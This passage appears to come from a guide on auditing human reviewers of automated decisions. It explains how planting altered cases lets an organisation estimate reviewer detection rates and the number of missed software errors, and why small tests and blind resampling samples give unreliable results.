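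The rate at which reviewers change proposed decisions is still worth collecting, because it can be informative when compared with other figures. If a bank's reviewers change 1% of proposed refusals, but its complaints team later reverses a third of the refusals that customers contest, the bank should investigate whether the first reviewers missed something. The difference doesn't prove that they did, because the customers who complain may have unusually strong cases.

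### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An organisation usually does not know how many errors its software has made, so it cannot directly calculate the share that reviewers catch. It can estimate this share by planting errors, which regulators recommend for testing reviewers. If an organisation adds 50 altered files to the reviewers' work and they notice eight, it can estimate that they catch about 16% of errors.

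The organisation can then also estimate how many errors the software made. In the example, reviewers found eight real errors. If those are 16% of the total, there were about 8 ÷ 0.16 = 50. About 42 therefore got through, although the organisation does not know which cases they are.

The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the organisation plants obvious mistakes and reviewers catch 40% of them, the same calculation gives only 20 real errors. The software and its reviewers would both look better than they are. Planted cases should therefore resemble mistakes that the software has made.

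Small tests are also unreliable. If a reviewer catches 8 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 29% (95% confidence interval). If they catch 2 of 10, the range is roughly 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use in judging anyone's work. An organisation with few planted cases should combine the results for the whole team before it judges individual reviewers.

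When cases have no clear right answer, a second person can reconsider a random sample of accepted outputs without seeing the software's result. In the example, 42 of the 990 accepted outputs were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about four errors. A sample of ten would probably contain none, and the organisation might wrongly conclude that its reviewers miss nothing.

An employer could run a similar test on its hiring managers by placing a few strong applications among the red ones. A manager who reads every file should find most of them. The manager in the ICO's case study only glances at red candidates before rejecting them, and so would probably reject all the strong ones too.
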